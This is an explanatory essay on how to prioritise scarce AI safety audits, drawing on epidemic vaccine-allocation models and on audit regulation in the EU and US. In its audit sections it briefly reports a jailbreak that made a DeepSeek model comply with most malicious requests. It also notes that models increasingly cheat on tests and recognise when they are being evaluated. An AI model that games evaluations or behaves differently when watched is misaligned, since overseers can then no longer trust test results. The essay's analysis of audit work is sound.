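# Should scarce AI safety audits go to the fastest-growing deployments or the largest? What vaccine-targeting models show

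## Too few safety audits, and three ways to rank who gets one

An AI safety audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by someone able to report serious flaws. Developers, private evaluators and government institutes all carry out audits. Together they have far too few people and hours to examine every system, so someone has to choose which systems come first.

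When vaccine runs short in an epidemic, public health authorities can send doses to the places where infection is spreading fastest or share them out by population. Epidemic modellers have spent decades working out when each policy prevents more illness. Auditors could similarly start with the AI deployments whose use is growing fastest or with the ones people already use most. A deployment is an AI system in use in a given product or setting, and a single model, the trained network underneath, can be part of thousands of deployments. How far the vaccine results apply to audits depends partly on what auditors do and whom they examine now, and partly on what "fastest" means, which isn't obvious.

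### What the examiners do

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. Evaluations often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI tested them and four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

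Red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system by people trying to make it fail. It most resembles penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for failures that aren't on any checklist and combine small weaknesses into a large one. CAISI's work on DeepSeek included simple adversarial tests. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Repeating a known technique takes little effort, but finding a new one takes skill. Brundage and colleagues note that red-teaming's effectiveness depends on the team's skill, so extra hours from inexperienced testers are a poor substitute.

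Strictly speaking, an audit compares what an organisation does with a standard or with the organisation's own claims. Part of this work is verification, which means confirming that a specific statement is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose combine verification with evaluation and require deep access to non-public information, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. The proposal covers "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They believed that this kind of auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The closest examples were work like that of METR, a non-profit evaluator, which reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. They count that review among the first audits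 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Each of these activities takes scarce expert time and can reveal a serious flaw. For deciding who comes first, those similarities matter more than the differences, so "safety audit" can refer to all of them except where the distinction changes the answer.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides examiners into three groups: the developer's own staff, outsiders the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders such as public bodies and academics. Based on nine auditing regimes in other high-risk industries, the paper concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Governance audits, security audits and tests that need only a model's outputs could go to a private market under public oversight.

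### Why capacity is short

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 people in January 2026, and Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff, as in nuclear safety. One such jurisdiction could therefore need about as many people as the entire field employed.

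Those people also get less time with each model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators had days to study a model before its release, where they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testing teams, and the developer capped the number of queries, so they hit the limit before they could finish a thorough test. These accounts come from a few testers, who have an interest in better access, but they fit the broader survey by Brundage and colleagues, which found that most evaluators get only the access of an ordinary user.

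Good tests have become expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, requiring models to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To do it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about these vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Easier tests cost less, but many models now score near the top, so the tests no longer separate them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, added that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated, so a good score takes more work to interpret.

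Chan traced the short windows and limited access to a single cause, which is that developers let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." If Chan is right, part of the shortage comes from a lack of permission, which hiring more auditors would not fix. Ranking a system first for an audit also achieves little if its owner refuses one.

Audits go out of date, which increases the demand for them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates audits into three levels. An audit of the model itself gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but needs the scarcest specialists. Its findings also go out of date fastest, because attackers invent new techniques and developers change the model. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid longer.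 Audits of governance, meaning who can stop a release and on what grounds, last longest and rely on skills that ordinary auditors already have. The paper cites an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, about three releases fall between annual audits.

There are also far more deployments than developers. Most people meet AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that use it without building it, as Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI pointed out to Axios. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave such companies out of their proposal, because a safety improvement in the underlying model reaches every product built on it, so an hour spent with the developer does more good. That is a good reason to start with developers, but deployments still need some attention, and Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk settings will need their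 own assessments. Nobody has the staff to assess every product that uses a language model.

Brundage and colleagues locate the main bottleneck in auditing at the most demanding levels of assurance. They expect that auditors could soon cover most frontier developers at the lower levels by drawing on academics and large professional firms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for the shortage by requiring developers who sign it to obtain independent external evaluations only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors.

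### Who gets examined now

A new release is the most common trigger for government testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* records that CAISI tested the model in November 2025, the same month that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came 22 days after Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released that model on 16 June 2026, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together within weeks of its release on 16 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST's list of publications for the centre, now called CAISSI, has similar entries on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.3 in August. For American systems, Newsday reported that an executive order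 of June 2026 set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced ones for up to a month before release. In all these cases, governments test a system because it is new and capable, regardless of how many people use it.

Private evaluators have more freedom to choose. Brundage and colleagues report that these evaluators weigh a system's expected risk against what they would learn from the work, for instance by trying out a new form of access.

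Legislators have mostly preferred numerical thresholds that are easy to check. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is by default considered capable enough to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (EY, 2025). Most of these criteria concern the model's characteristics and capabilities, but two concern its users. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, and the number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no set threshold (Annex XIII, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

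Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois, California and New York share two tests for identifying a large developer. It must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its group must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York also sets a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, each large developer there must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before this duty begins, and the revenue test adds a further delay because it uses the preceding year's figures. If a young developer's revenue for 2029 passes $500 million in March, it becomes a large developer in January 2030 and its duty to hire an auditor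 begins that April, about thirteen months after it passed the revenue threshold.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users to determine which services must be audited. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU falls under stricter duties, including, under Article 37, an independent audit at least once a year at the company's own expense. The Commission first applied the rule to an AI chatbot on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties such as assessing the risks the service poses to minors and to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gives 159 million monthly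 users for the six months to March 2026, far above the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives an earlier figure of 120.4 million, which OpenAI had disclosed by October 2025 for ChatGPT's search feature. The two counts may not cover the same thing, but if they do, the number of users grew by about a third between disclosures. That growth had no bearing on the legal test, which a service with a steady 46 million users would also meet.

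The newest arrangement has no numerical test. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and on 3 December they and the administration's AI task force agreed on its first deadlines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Whether or not the six comply, several of the largest developers will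 be looking for outside auditors in the same month, in a field that had a few hundred specialists at the start of the year.

All of these criteria measure size or capability rather than growth. A recital to the EU AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to covering growth, because it says thresholds could take account of the number of users a model "may affect". A regulator could read that as an invitation to forecast, but the recital includes no rate of increase and no method for estimating one.

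Among evaluators, CAISI's work on DeepSeek comes closest to an exception, because NIST reported among its findings that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The stated reason for the evaluation, however, is the administration's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to evaluate frontier models from China. The centre must also assess the adoption of foreign systems, so it measured growth in a developer it had already chosen on other grounds. Similarly, CAISI began evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking without waiting to see whether anyone would adopt it. A month after release, that model's downloads were 10% of DeepSeek R1's at the same age and under 5% of the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

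There are decent reasons for leaving growth out. Brundage and colleagues observe that thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending are imperfect stand-ins for risk, but are easy to administer and predictable for companies. They also argue that the most capable systems are the least well understood because they are new, which is a reason to test at release. But a threshold only separates the developers above it from those below. If there are too few auditors for everyone above it, somebody still has to decide who goes first.

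### Volume, weekly increase and growth rate

A rise of nearly 1,000% means about eleven times as many downloads, but the starting point could have been a thousand or a million. Any ranking by growth has this problem, so it helps to distinguish three quantities.

Take an invented deployment, a homework assistant inside a school-software package. Pupils used it 200,000 times last week and 220,000 times this week. Measured from last week, its volume is 200,000 uses per week. Its weekly increase is 20,000, the number of uses it added. Its growth rate, written *g*, is the increase as a share of the volume: 20,000 / 200,000 = 0.10, or 10% a week. The three fit together in one line:

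weekly increase = volume × growth rate

As volume grows, the growth rate and the weekly increase can't both stay constant. If the growth rate *g* holds at 10%, each week's increase is 10% of a larger total, so the increase grows too. This is exponential growth, and after *t* weeks the volume is 200,000 × (1 + *g*)^*t*. If the assistant instead gains 20,000 uses every week, its growth is linear and its growth rate falls, although the first week's increase is the same in both cases.

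| Week | Volume at a steady 10% a week | Next weekly increase | Volume at a steady 20,000 a week | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 10% |
| 10 | about 519,000 | about 52,000 | 400,000 | 5% |
| 20 | about 1,346,000 | about 135,000 | 600,000 | 3.3% |

Under exponential growth, volume takes the same number of weeks to double whatever its size. This doubling time equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and is about 7.3 weeks at 10% growth a week. Growth at that rate cannot last long, because it would multiply use 142 times over a full year, and there would probably be too few pupils to sustain it. A growth rate measures the recent past, and using it as a forecast adds the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate.

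Each quantity gives a way to rank deployments, and the rankings can disagree. Ranking by volume favours deployments that are already large. Ranking by growth rate favours very small ones, since a product that goes from 10 uses to 30 in a week has grown by 200% even though almost nobody has used it. Ranking by weekly increase falls between the two, because a deployment can rank high by being large and growing modestly or by being mid-sized and growing fast. "The fastest-growing deployment" could reasonably mean the one with the highest growth rate or the largest weekly increase.

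### The same quantities in an epidemic

The simplest standard epidemic model sorts a population into three groups: susceptible people, who can catch the infection; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. Infection moves people from the first group to the second, and recovery moves them to the third. A fully effective vaccine makes a susceptible person immune without infection.

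A hypothetical town of 100,000 has 100 infected people, and nearly everyone else is susceptible. Each infected person stays infectious for a week on average and infects 1.5 others in that time. This average number of new infections per infected person is the reproduction number, *R*. The outbreak grows while *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. *R* falls as the outbreak goes on because more of the people an infected person meets are already immune. It reaches 1 when a third of the town is immune, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

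At the start, the 100 infected people cause new infections at a rate of about 150 a week. This rate is the incidence, the number of new infections per unit of time, which modellers often divide by the population to compare places of different sizes. Each susceptible resident becomes infected at a rate of 150 / 100,000, or 0.0015 a week, which is called the force of infection. Multiplying the force of infection by the number of susceptible people gives the incidence.

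Meanwhile about 100 people a week recover, so the number infected is rising by only 50 a week. Dividing that by the 100 already infected gives an infection growth rate, *r*, of 0.5 a week. In this model *r* equals (*R* − 1) divided by the average infectious period. New cases cause further cases before the week is out, so after a full week the number infected is up by about 65%. The doubling time is ln 2 / *r*, or just under ten days.

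*R* and *r* are easy to confuse, but ranking outbreaks by *R* is not the same as ranking them by speed, because *R* counts infections per infected person and has no unit of time. If people stayed infectious for four weeks and still infected 1.5 others each, *R* would be unchanged, but *r* would drop to 0.125 a week and the outbreak would take five and a half weeks to double.

Incidence is a gross figure, whereas a deployment's weekly increase is net (new use minus lapsed use). The weekly increase therefore corresponds to the town's net increase of 50, not its 150 new infections. An outbreak with *R* at exactly 1 can produce hundreds of new infections every week and have a growth rate of zero.

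When vaccine doses are scarce, the simplest policy is proportional, or pro-rata, allocation, which divides doses according to population. If a town of 100,000 and a city of 200,000 share 30,000 doses, the town gets 10,000 and the city gets 20,000, enough for a tenth of the residents in each, regardless of where the infections are. The AI equivalent would be to divide auditor hours in proportion to volume. The main alternative is hotspot targeting, which gives doses first to the place with the most transmission or the most new infections.

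The hotspot can be hard to find. Suppose the city has 600 new infections a week and *R* at 1, while the town has its 150 a week and an *r* of 0.5. The city has more new infections in total and per head, so a planner working from this week's incidence would send the doses there. But if both trends continue, the town's incidence will pass the city's in less than three weeks.

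## Why epidemic models send scarce doses where new infections are most frequent

A planner who sends the doses to the city because it has more new infections per head this week is following a rule that epidemiologists have derived mathematically. Wallinga, van Boven and Lipsitch (2010), in *Optimizing infectious disease interventions during an emerging epidemic*, showed that, under a broad class of assumptions, authorities cut transmission most by targeting the group with the highest individual risk of infection. When the scarce resource is vaccine for susceptible people, the force of infection is the right measure of that risk. The rule suits the early weeks of an epidemic because planners can apply it with the case data they already have, without knowing how fast infections are growing or how often each group infects every other group.

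### What one dose prevents

A dose of a perfectly effective vaccine keeps a susceptible person from catching the disease and from passing it on. The value of protecting that person depends on how likely they were to catch the disease, which is the force of infection. The value of preventing transmission depends on how many people they would have infected, directly and through longer chains.

The number of people a vaccinated person would have infected is much harder to observe, since case reports record who fell ill but rarely who infected them. Miura, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, address this by assuming that risky contacts are reciprocal. If a student could catch the infection from a shop worker when they meet, the shop worker could also catch it from the student. On that assumption, the groups that catch the infection most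 are also the best placed to spread it, so a group's rate of new infections can be used to estimate how much a dose protects both its recipient and the people they would have infected.

Multiplying the two halves gives what Miura and colleagues call the importance weight of a group. Leaving out the terms that are the same for every group, it is:

weight = force of infection × incidence per head = (*x* / *s*) × (*x* / *n*)

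Here *x* is the number of new infections in the group per unit of time, *s* is the number of members still susceptible, and *n* is the total number of members. Early in an epidemic, *s* and *n* are nearly equal, so the weight is close to the square of the incidence per head. If people in one district are catching the infection at twice the rate of people in another, a dose in the first district does about four times as much to slow the epidemic.

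The two fractions have different denominators because vaccinators don't usually test people for immunity first, and a dose does nothing for someone already immune. If vaccinators could pick out susceptible people, each dose would have a weight of (*x* / *s*)², and ranking by force of infection alone would be correct, as in the rule of Wallinga and colleagues. Later in an epidemic, whether vaccinators can test can change which group should come first. Suppose two districts have 10,000 people each. In the first, 3,000 are still susceptible and 60 were infected last week. In the second, 9,000 are susceptible and 120 were infected. The force of infection is higher in the first district (2% a week against 1.3%), so it should come first if vaccinators can test. If they can't, seven in ten doses there go to people who are already immune. The weights are then 0.00012 and 0.00016, so the second district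 should come first.

The full formula also includes the vaccine's efficacy, which covers both its protection against infection and its effect on transmission. Another term corrects for groups whose members pass the infection on more easily, or catch it less easily, than their contacts alone would suggest. Neither term affects the ranking if every group gets the same vaccine and responds to the infection in the same way.

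So far the goal has been to prevent infections. To prevent deaths, Miura and colleagues multiply each group's weight by the probability that an infected member dies, and to prevent hospital admissions, by the probability that one is admitted. This can reverse the order of priority. Suppose people in their twenties catch a disease at five times the rate of people in their seventies, so their weight for infections is about 25 times as high. If an infected person in their seventies is 500 times as likely to die, the older group's weight for deaths is about 20 times the younger group's. The multiplication is a little crude because the formula, as written, applies the vaccinated group's death rate to all the infections a dose prevents, including those in other groups.

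Two other papers support giving severity this much influence. Keeling and White (2010), in *Targeting vaccination against novel infections*, modelled pandemic influenza in a population where a tenth of people caused most of the transmission and a different tenth was at high risk of severe illness. Data on the 2009 pandemic in England suggested that severe outcomes were at least nine times as likely in people with underlying health problems. With a ratio that large, vaccinating the high-risk tenth first was better in the vast majority of realistic scenarios. The exceptions combined very high transmission among the spreaders with a very early start to vaccination. Penn and Donnelly (2023), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Vaccination Policies*, proved that as a vulnerable group becomes smaller and its members more vulnerable, any fixed policy that makes the group wait eventually does worse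 than one that vaccinates it first, whatever the other groups are like.

### Allocating doses one at a time

The weight gives the value of the next dose only, because each dose changes the situation slightly. Miura and colleagues therefore allocate the stock one unit at a time, where a unit is however many doses it takes to immunise one person fully:

1. Choose the objective: fewest infections, fewest hospital admissions or fewest deaths.
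2. Calculate the weight for every combination of age group and vaccine type.
3. Find the combination with the largest weight.
4. Give one unit of that vaccine to that age group.
5. Lower the weights for that age group, for all vaccine types, since it now has fewer people left to infect or be infected. Leave the other groups' weights alone.
6. Go back to step 3, and continue until the stock runs out.

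Step 5 stops the procedure from giving everything to one group, because each unit lowers the top group's weight until another group overtakes it. Keeling and White used a similar dose-by-dose method for influenza in Britain, giving each dose to the age group where it would reduce the epidemic's growth most. The first doses went to children aged 5 to 14 and then to people aged 15 to 24, who mix most. But with enough vaccine for half the population, the best plan vaccinated a higher proportion of 25-to-44-year-olds than of the groups that had come first. Targeting mattered less the later vaccination began, because many people in the age groups that mix most had already been infected.

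Computer scientists call a procedure like this "greedy" because it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead. The result is optimal for a small stock of vaccine, but Miura and colleagues warn that with a larger stock, taking the best next step each time may not produce the best overall plan. In one of their runs, with enough vaccine for 80% of the Dutch population, the allocation designed to minimise infections did clearly better at first but finished about level with those designed to minimise hospital admissions and deaths.

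They tested the method on a simulated epidemic in which each infected person initially infected 1.2 others, with five days between one generation of infections and the next. The simulation used Dutch contact patterns from June 2020, but the algorithm used only the incidence and force of infection in each age group up to day 45. Vaccine for 40% of the population took effect on day 50. The algorithm's allocation did better in most cases than vaccinating at random, from old to young or from young to old. The exceptions were that it only matched vaccinating from young to old for preventing infections, and from old to young for preventing hospital admissions and deaths. A planner who guessed the right simple rule would have done equally well, so the calculation was useful for identifying that rule.

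The same thing happened with real Dutch data from October 2020. To minimise infections, the algorithm gave the more effective vaccines to people aged 21 to 30. To minimise deaths, it finished vaccinating the over-60s before moving to the next age group, which matched the policy the Dutch government adopted.

Miura and colleagues give four conditions for using the method:

- The epidemic grows exponentially over the period in question.
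- Risky contacts are reciprocal.
- The period over which authorities count new infections is long enough. More than two generations of infection keeps the error small, which means more than ten days if a generation takes five.
- The distribution of infection risk between age groups doesn't change much.

The first and last conditions describe an outbreak that has settled into a pattern where every group's infections grow at the same rate. The town and the city from the earlier example don't fit that pattern, because the town's share of infections is rising. This week's incidence is therefore a poor guide to next month's, and the rule can't determine which place should get the doses. Planners can partly make up for this by working in batches. Miura and colleagues suggest, for example, allocating enough vaccine for a tenth of the population over two weeks and then rerunning the calculation on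 new data.

The method also depends on how well authorities count infections, since a rarely tested group will look safer than it is. Even when all four conditions hold, the rule minimises near-term transmission, which may not minimise infections over the whole epidemic. Penn and Donnelly found that when vaccine is very scarce, the most infectious group is not always the best one to vaccinate, even if everyone is equally vulnerable.

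### Why percentage growth gives a different order

A hotspot here is a place with many new infections per head, not necessarily one where infections are rising by the largest percentage. The rule of Wallinga and colleagues and the weight of Miura and colleagues both use new infections per head. In the settled state that their method assumes, percentage growth is the same in every group, so it can't be used to rank them.

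An invented example with original calculations shows why. Two groups, A and B, have the same number of members, and almost everyone is still susceptible. People in A meet each other a lot, people in B much less, and there is some contact between the groups. Modellers record this in a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new infections one infected person causes in each group:

| | Caused by one infected person in A | Caused by one infected person in B |
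|---|---|---|
| New infections in A | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| New infections in B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On its own, B's outbreak would halve with each generation. But A keeps infecting people in B. If each group starts with 100 infections, the next five generations look like this:

| Generation | New infections in A | Growth in A | New infections in B | Growth in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 180 | 80% | 80 | −20% |
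| 2 | 294 | 63% | 94 | 18% |
| 3 | 469 | 60% | 135 | 44% |
| 4 | 744 | 59% | 208 | 54% |
| 5 | 1,179 | 58% | 327 | 57% |

Both groups eventually grow at the same rate. The shared growth factor λ is the larger solution of (1.5 − λ)(0.5 − λ) = 0.3², which is about 1.583, or 58% growth per generation. Once the rates match, A has about 3.6 times as many new infections as B, a ratio given by 0.3 / (λ − 1.5). Someone comparing only growth rates would conclude that it makes no difference where the doses go.

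Which group gets the vaccine makes a large difference. If there is enough for a tenth of one group, using it all in A lowers growth from 58% to 44% per generation, while using it all in B lowers growth only to 57%. Sharing it equally, which is proportional allocation here because the groups are the same size, lowers growth to 50%. The importance weight predicts this well. Incidence per head is 3.6 times as high in A, and 3.6 squared is about 13, so a dose in A should lower growth about 13 times as much as a dose in B.

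Before the groups' growth rates settle, ranking by growth can send doses to the wrong group. Suppose the infection starts with 100 cases in A and none in B. The next three generations bring 150, 234 and 369 infections in A, and 30, 60 and 100 in B. B's infections first double and then rise by 67%, while A's rise by 56% and then 58%. B's grow faster because the infection reached B later and is still catching up. A planner who ranked by percentage growth would send the doses to B, where they would do very little.

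The example depends on the groups being linked. If A and B had no contact, A's infections would grow by 50% per generation and B's would halve, so the growth rates would at least show which outbreak was going to become large. Many real places fall between these cases, and how strongly they are linked helps determine when hotspot targeting does worse than sharing. Still, the theory ranks groups by how often their members are catching the infection now, so citing it as a reason to audit the AI deployment with the highest growth rate is a misreading.

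### Simulated epidemics: targeting against sharing by population

The theory gives the value of one more dose in an idealised outbreak. Modellers study the effect of handing out millions of doses over several months by simulating the whole epidemic under different policies and comparing the totals.

In *Strategic spatiotemporal vaccine distribution increases the survival rate in an infectious disease*, Grauer, Löwen and Liebchen (2020) found the largest benefit from targeting. They simulated a population as particles that wander at random and infect others nearby. Each infected particle initially infected 2.5 others, the disease lasted 14 days, and there was enough vaccine to cover a tenth of the population in that time. They compared three policies. The "demographic" policy allocated doses in proportion to each region's population, and the "infection weighted" policy allocated them in proportion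 to each region's new infections. The "focusing" policy gave every dose to the region with the most new infections until a second region had as many, then supplied both until a third had as many, and so on.

Under the demographic policy, infections peaked about 30 days after vaccination began, with 2% of the population infected at once. Under the infection-weighted policy, the peak came about two weeks earlier and was half as high, at 1%. Focusing lowered it to 0.6%. Weighting by infections cut deaths by more than half compared with the demographic policy, and focusing nearly halved them again.

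The benefit was smaller in some other versions of the model. When Grauer and colleagues arranged the population into cities of realistic sizes, both targeted policies halved deaths, with little difference between them. When each infected person infected only about one other, focusing prevented about 35% of the deaths. In most runs the authorities knew about every infection immediately, which is unrealistic, so Grauer and colleagues also tested reporting delays of two and seven days in the version with cities. Even with the seven-day delay, focusing led to fewer deaths than the demographic policy.

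The factor of two comes from a model of particles moving at random, so I would put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size. Grauer and colleagues limit the result to populations that mix well locally and infections that are unevenly spread, and they call for tests in more detailed models. Their focusing policy ranks regions by the number of new infections, whereas the rule of Wallinga and colleagues uses new infections per head. The two give the same order when regions have equal populations, but otherwise ranking by number favours large cities.

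Keeling and White used a more realistic map, which divides Great Britain into 408 districts linked by the commuter journeys recorded in the 2001 census. Their model follows an influenza-like infection in which each case initially infects 1.4 others, while the authorities vaccinate a fixed number of people nationally each day. Keeling and White compared five ways of dividing the doses between districts: at random, which amounts to proportional allocation, or according to the proportion of residents who are currently susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated. They varied the speed of vaccination, its starting date, the number of districts initially infected and how much transmission differed between districts. They ran each combination 100 times with every policy and recorded which policy most often led to the fewest cases.

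If transmission was identical everywhere, the best policy depended on timing. Targeting by current infections generally worked best when vaccination began as soon as cases appeared, but some later campaigns did better by favouring districts with more susceptible people. Keeling and White consider identical transmission unlikely, however. When they let it vary, targeting by current infections worked best in the overwhelming majority of scenarios, and did so consistently once their measure of variation reached 0.2. The differences between districts don't have to be extreme to reach that level. At 0.2, a district one standard deviation above the middle has an initial reproduction number of about 1.7, and a district one standard deviation below has about 1.1.

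Epidemic models send scarce doses to the worst-affected districts for two reasons. Vaccinating there slows the spread to other districts, which gains time to vaccinate those too. And where transmission differs, the districts with many infections now tend to be heading for larger epidemics. Growth matters to the second reason because a district where the infection has been growing quickly for several weeks usually has a lot of it, so the current level partly reflects past growth. But the level can be a poor guide to growth when an outbreak has only just arrived, as it had in group B.

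This is stronger evidence for targeting than the particle model, because the geography is real and the result holds across many assumptions. But the comparison shows only which policy did best, not how many cases it prevented. It also leaves out differences in age and medical risk, which can matter more than location. The benefit of targeting also has to be weighed against the benefit of starting early. In one of Keeling and White's simpler models, starting vaccination early helped far more than vaccinating quickly. The UK ordered 90 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine in May 2009 but could not start using them until October. By the end of February 2010, when the pandemic had effectively died out, about five million people in priority groups had been vaccinated.

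*Optimizing spatial allocation of seasonal influenza vaccine under temporal constraints* (Venkatramanan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer search to find the best allocation instead of fixing a rule in advance. Its model covers influenza in every US county, with travel based on commuting surveys for short journeys and airline data for long ones, and is fitted to the 2014–15 season. Vaccine arrives week by week, and a greedy algorithm decides how much each state gets by simulating the results. Each state then divides its share between counties by population. This allocation led to considerably fewer total infections than pro-rata allocation between states, and the improvement was greater with a more effective vaccine and in seasons of moderate intensity. The allocation resembled ring vaccination (vaccinating around known cases), with neighbouring states in place of a patient's contacts,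 which suggests that a dose may prevent more infections near a hotspot than in it.

Keithley, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing greedy vaccine allocation algorithms for metapopulation disease models*, asked how much an authority loses by allocating vaccine greedily. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation of the best allocation between linked places in every case, though the difficult cases may be rare in practice. If each extra batch of vaccine always achieves less than the one before, the greedy result is at least 63% as good as the best possible one. Vaccination doesn't follow this pattern exactly, but they found signs that it comes fairly close.

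They then tested the algorithms on models of New Hampshire (10 counties), Iowa (99) and Texas (254), against simple alternatives such as allocation by population. The greedy algorithms beat the alternatives in a majority of settings and were close to optimal in most of the New Hampshire cases, where the optimum could be calculated. In some settings they spared up to nine million more people than the worst-performing alternative, which was not necessarily allocation by population. The model also assumes that everyone offered a vaccine accepts it, that it always works, and that all the doses go out before the disease has spread. It further assumes that the authority receiving the doses knows exactly where the first infections are, which no real authority ever has.

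Both studies support targeting in general, because some unequal allocation usually beat sharing doses by population, but they don't show that the worst-hit place should always come first. Their algorithms need a working model of the epidemic to find where a dose prevents the most infections. Authorities without such a model can use current incidence as a shortcut, and Keeling and White's work suggests that it is a fairly good one.

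### Hotspot programmes for COVID-19

Several governments targeted vaccines by area in 2021. That April, British Columbia prioritised people aged 40 and over in 13 high-transmission communities for the AstraZeneca vaccine, according to *Strengthening access to and confidence in COVID-19 vaccines among equity-deserving populations*. The UK considered growth as well as the level of infection. Its "surge vaccination" against the Delta variant covered areas with high prevalence or rapidly growing outbreaks, according to *Assessing COVID-19 vaccination strategies in varied demographics using an individual-based model*.

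Ontario's programme is a useful case because scientists published a forecast of its benefits beforehand. The province first divided vaccine between regions by population and then gave priority mainly by age. In March 2021 it added neighbourhood risk to its plan. Its scientific advisers had projected that using age and neighbourhood together would prevent 3,767 more infections and 168 more deaths than using age alone, according to the Ontario COVID-19 Science Advisory Table's *Mobile On-Site COVID-19 Vaccination of Naturally Occurring Retirement Communities by Neighbourhood Risk*.

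By early April the doses were still not reaching the hotspots. *A Vaccination Strategy for Ontario COVID-19 Hotspots and Essential Workers* (Mishra, Stall and colleagues, 2021) ranked the province's 509 neighbourhoods by infections per head since the start of the pandemic and divided them into ten groups of equal population. The worst-affected tenth had nine times the recent incidence of the least affected, yet people in the least affected tenth were 1.5 times as likely to have had a first dose. Allocating doses proportionally between regions had not made coverage proportional within them. Many people in the hotspots were essential workers, who faced barriers to getting vaccinated.

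Mishra and colleagues then modelled two ways of using three million doses over 30 days. One continued the initial plan, which already included some extra vaccine for hotspots to even out coverage. The other sent half of all doses to the 74 neighbourhoods in the two worst-affected tenths, for anyone aged 16 or over, and spread the other half evenly across the province for people aged 60 and over. The projections cover 9 April to 7 June 2021:

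| | No further vaccination | Initial plan | Hotspot plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 313,124 | 231,531 | 174,738 |
| Hospital admissions | 12,352 | 8,003 | 6,272 |
| Intensive care admissions | 1,833 | 1,191 | 933 |
| Deaths | 4,740 | 2,745 | 2,228 |

The hotspot plan has about 25% fewer infections and 19% fewer deaths than the initial plan. It takes 22 vaccinations to prevent one infection, compared with 37 under the initial plan. Infections also fall among people over 60, even though those outside the hotspots wait longer for their doses, because fewer younger people are infected and able to infect them. The benefit is well below the factor of two in the particle model, which seems plausible because the comparison covers two months and the initial plan already included some targeting. Mishra and colleagues think the true benefit would be larger, since they modelled the hotspots separately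 and so left out any infections that residents would have passed to other neighbourhoods.

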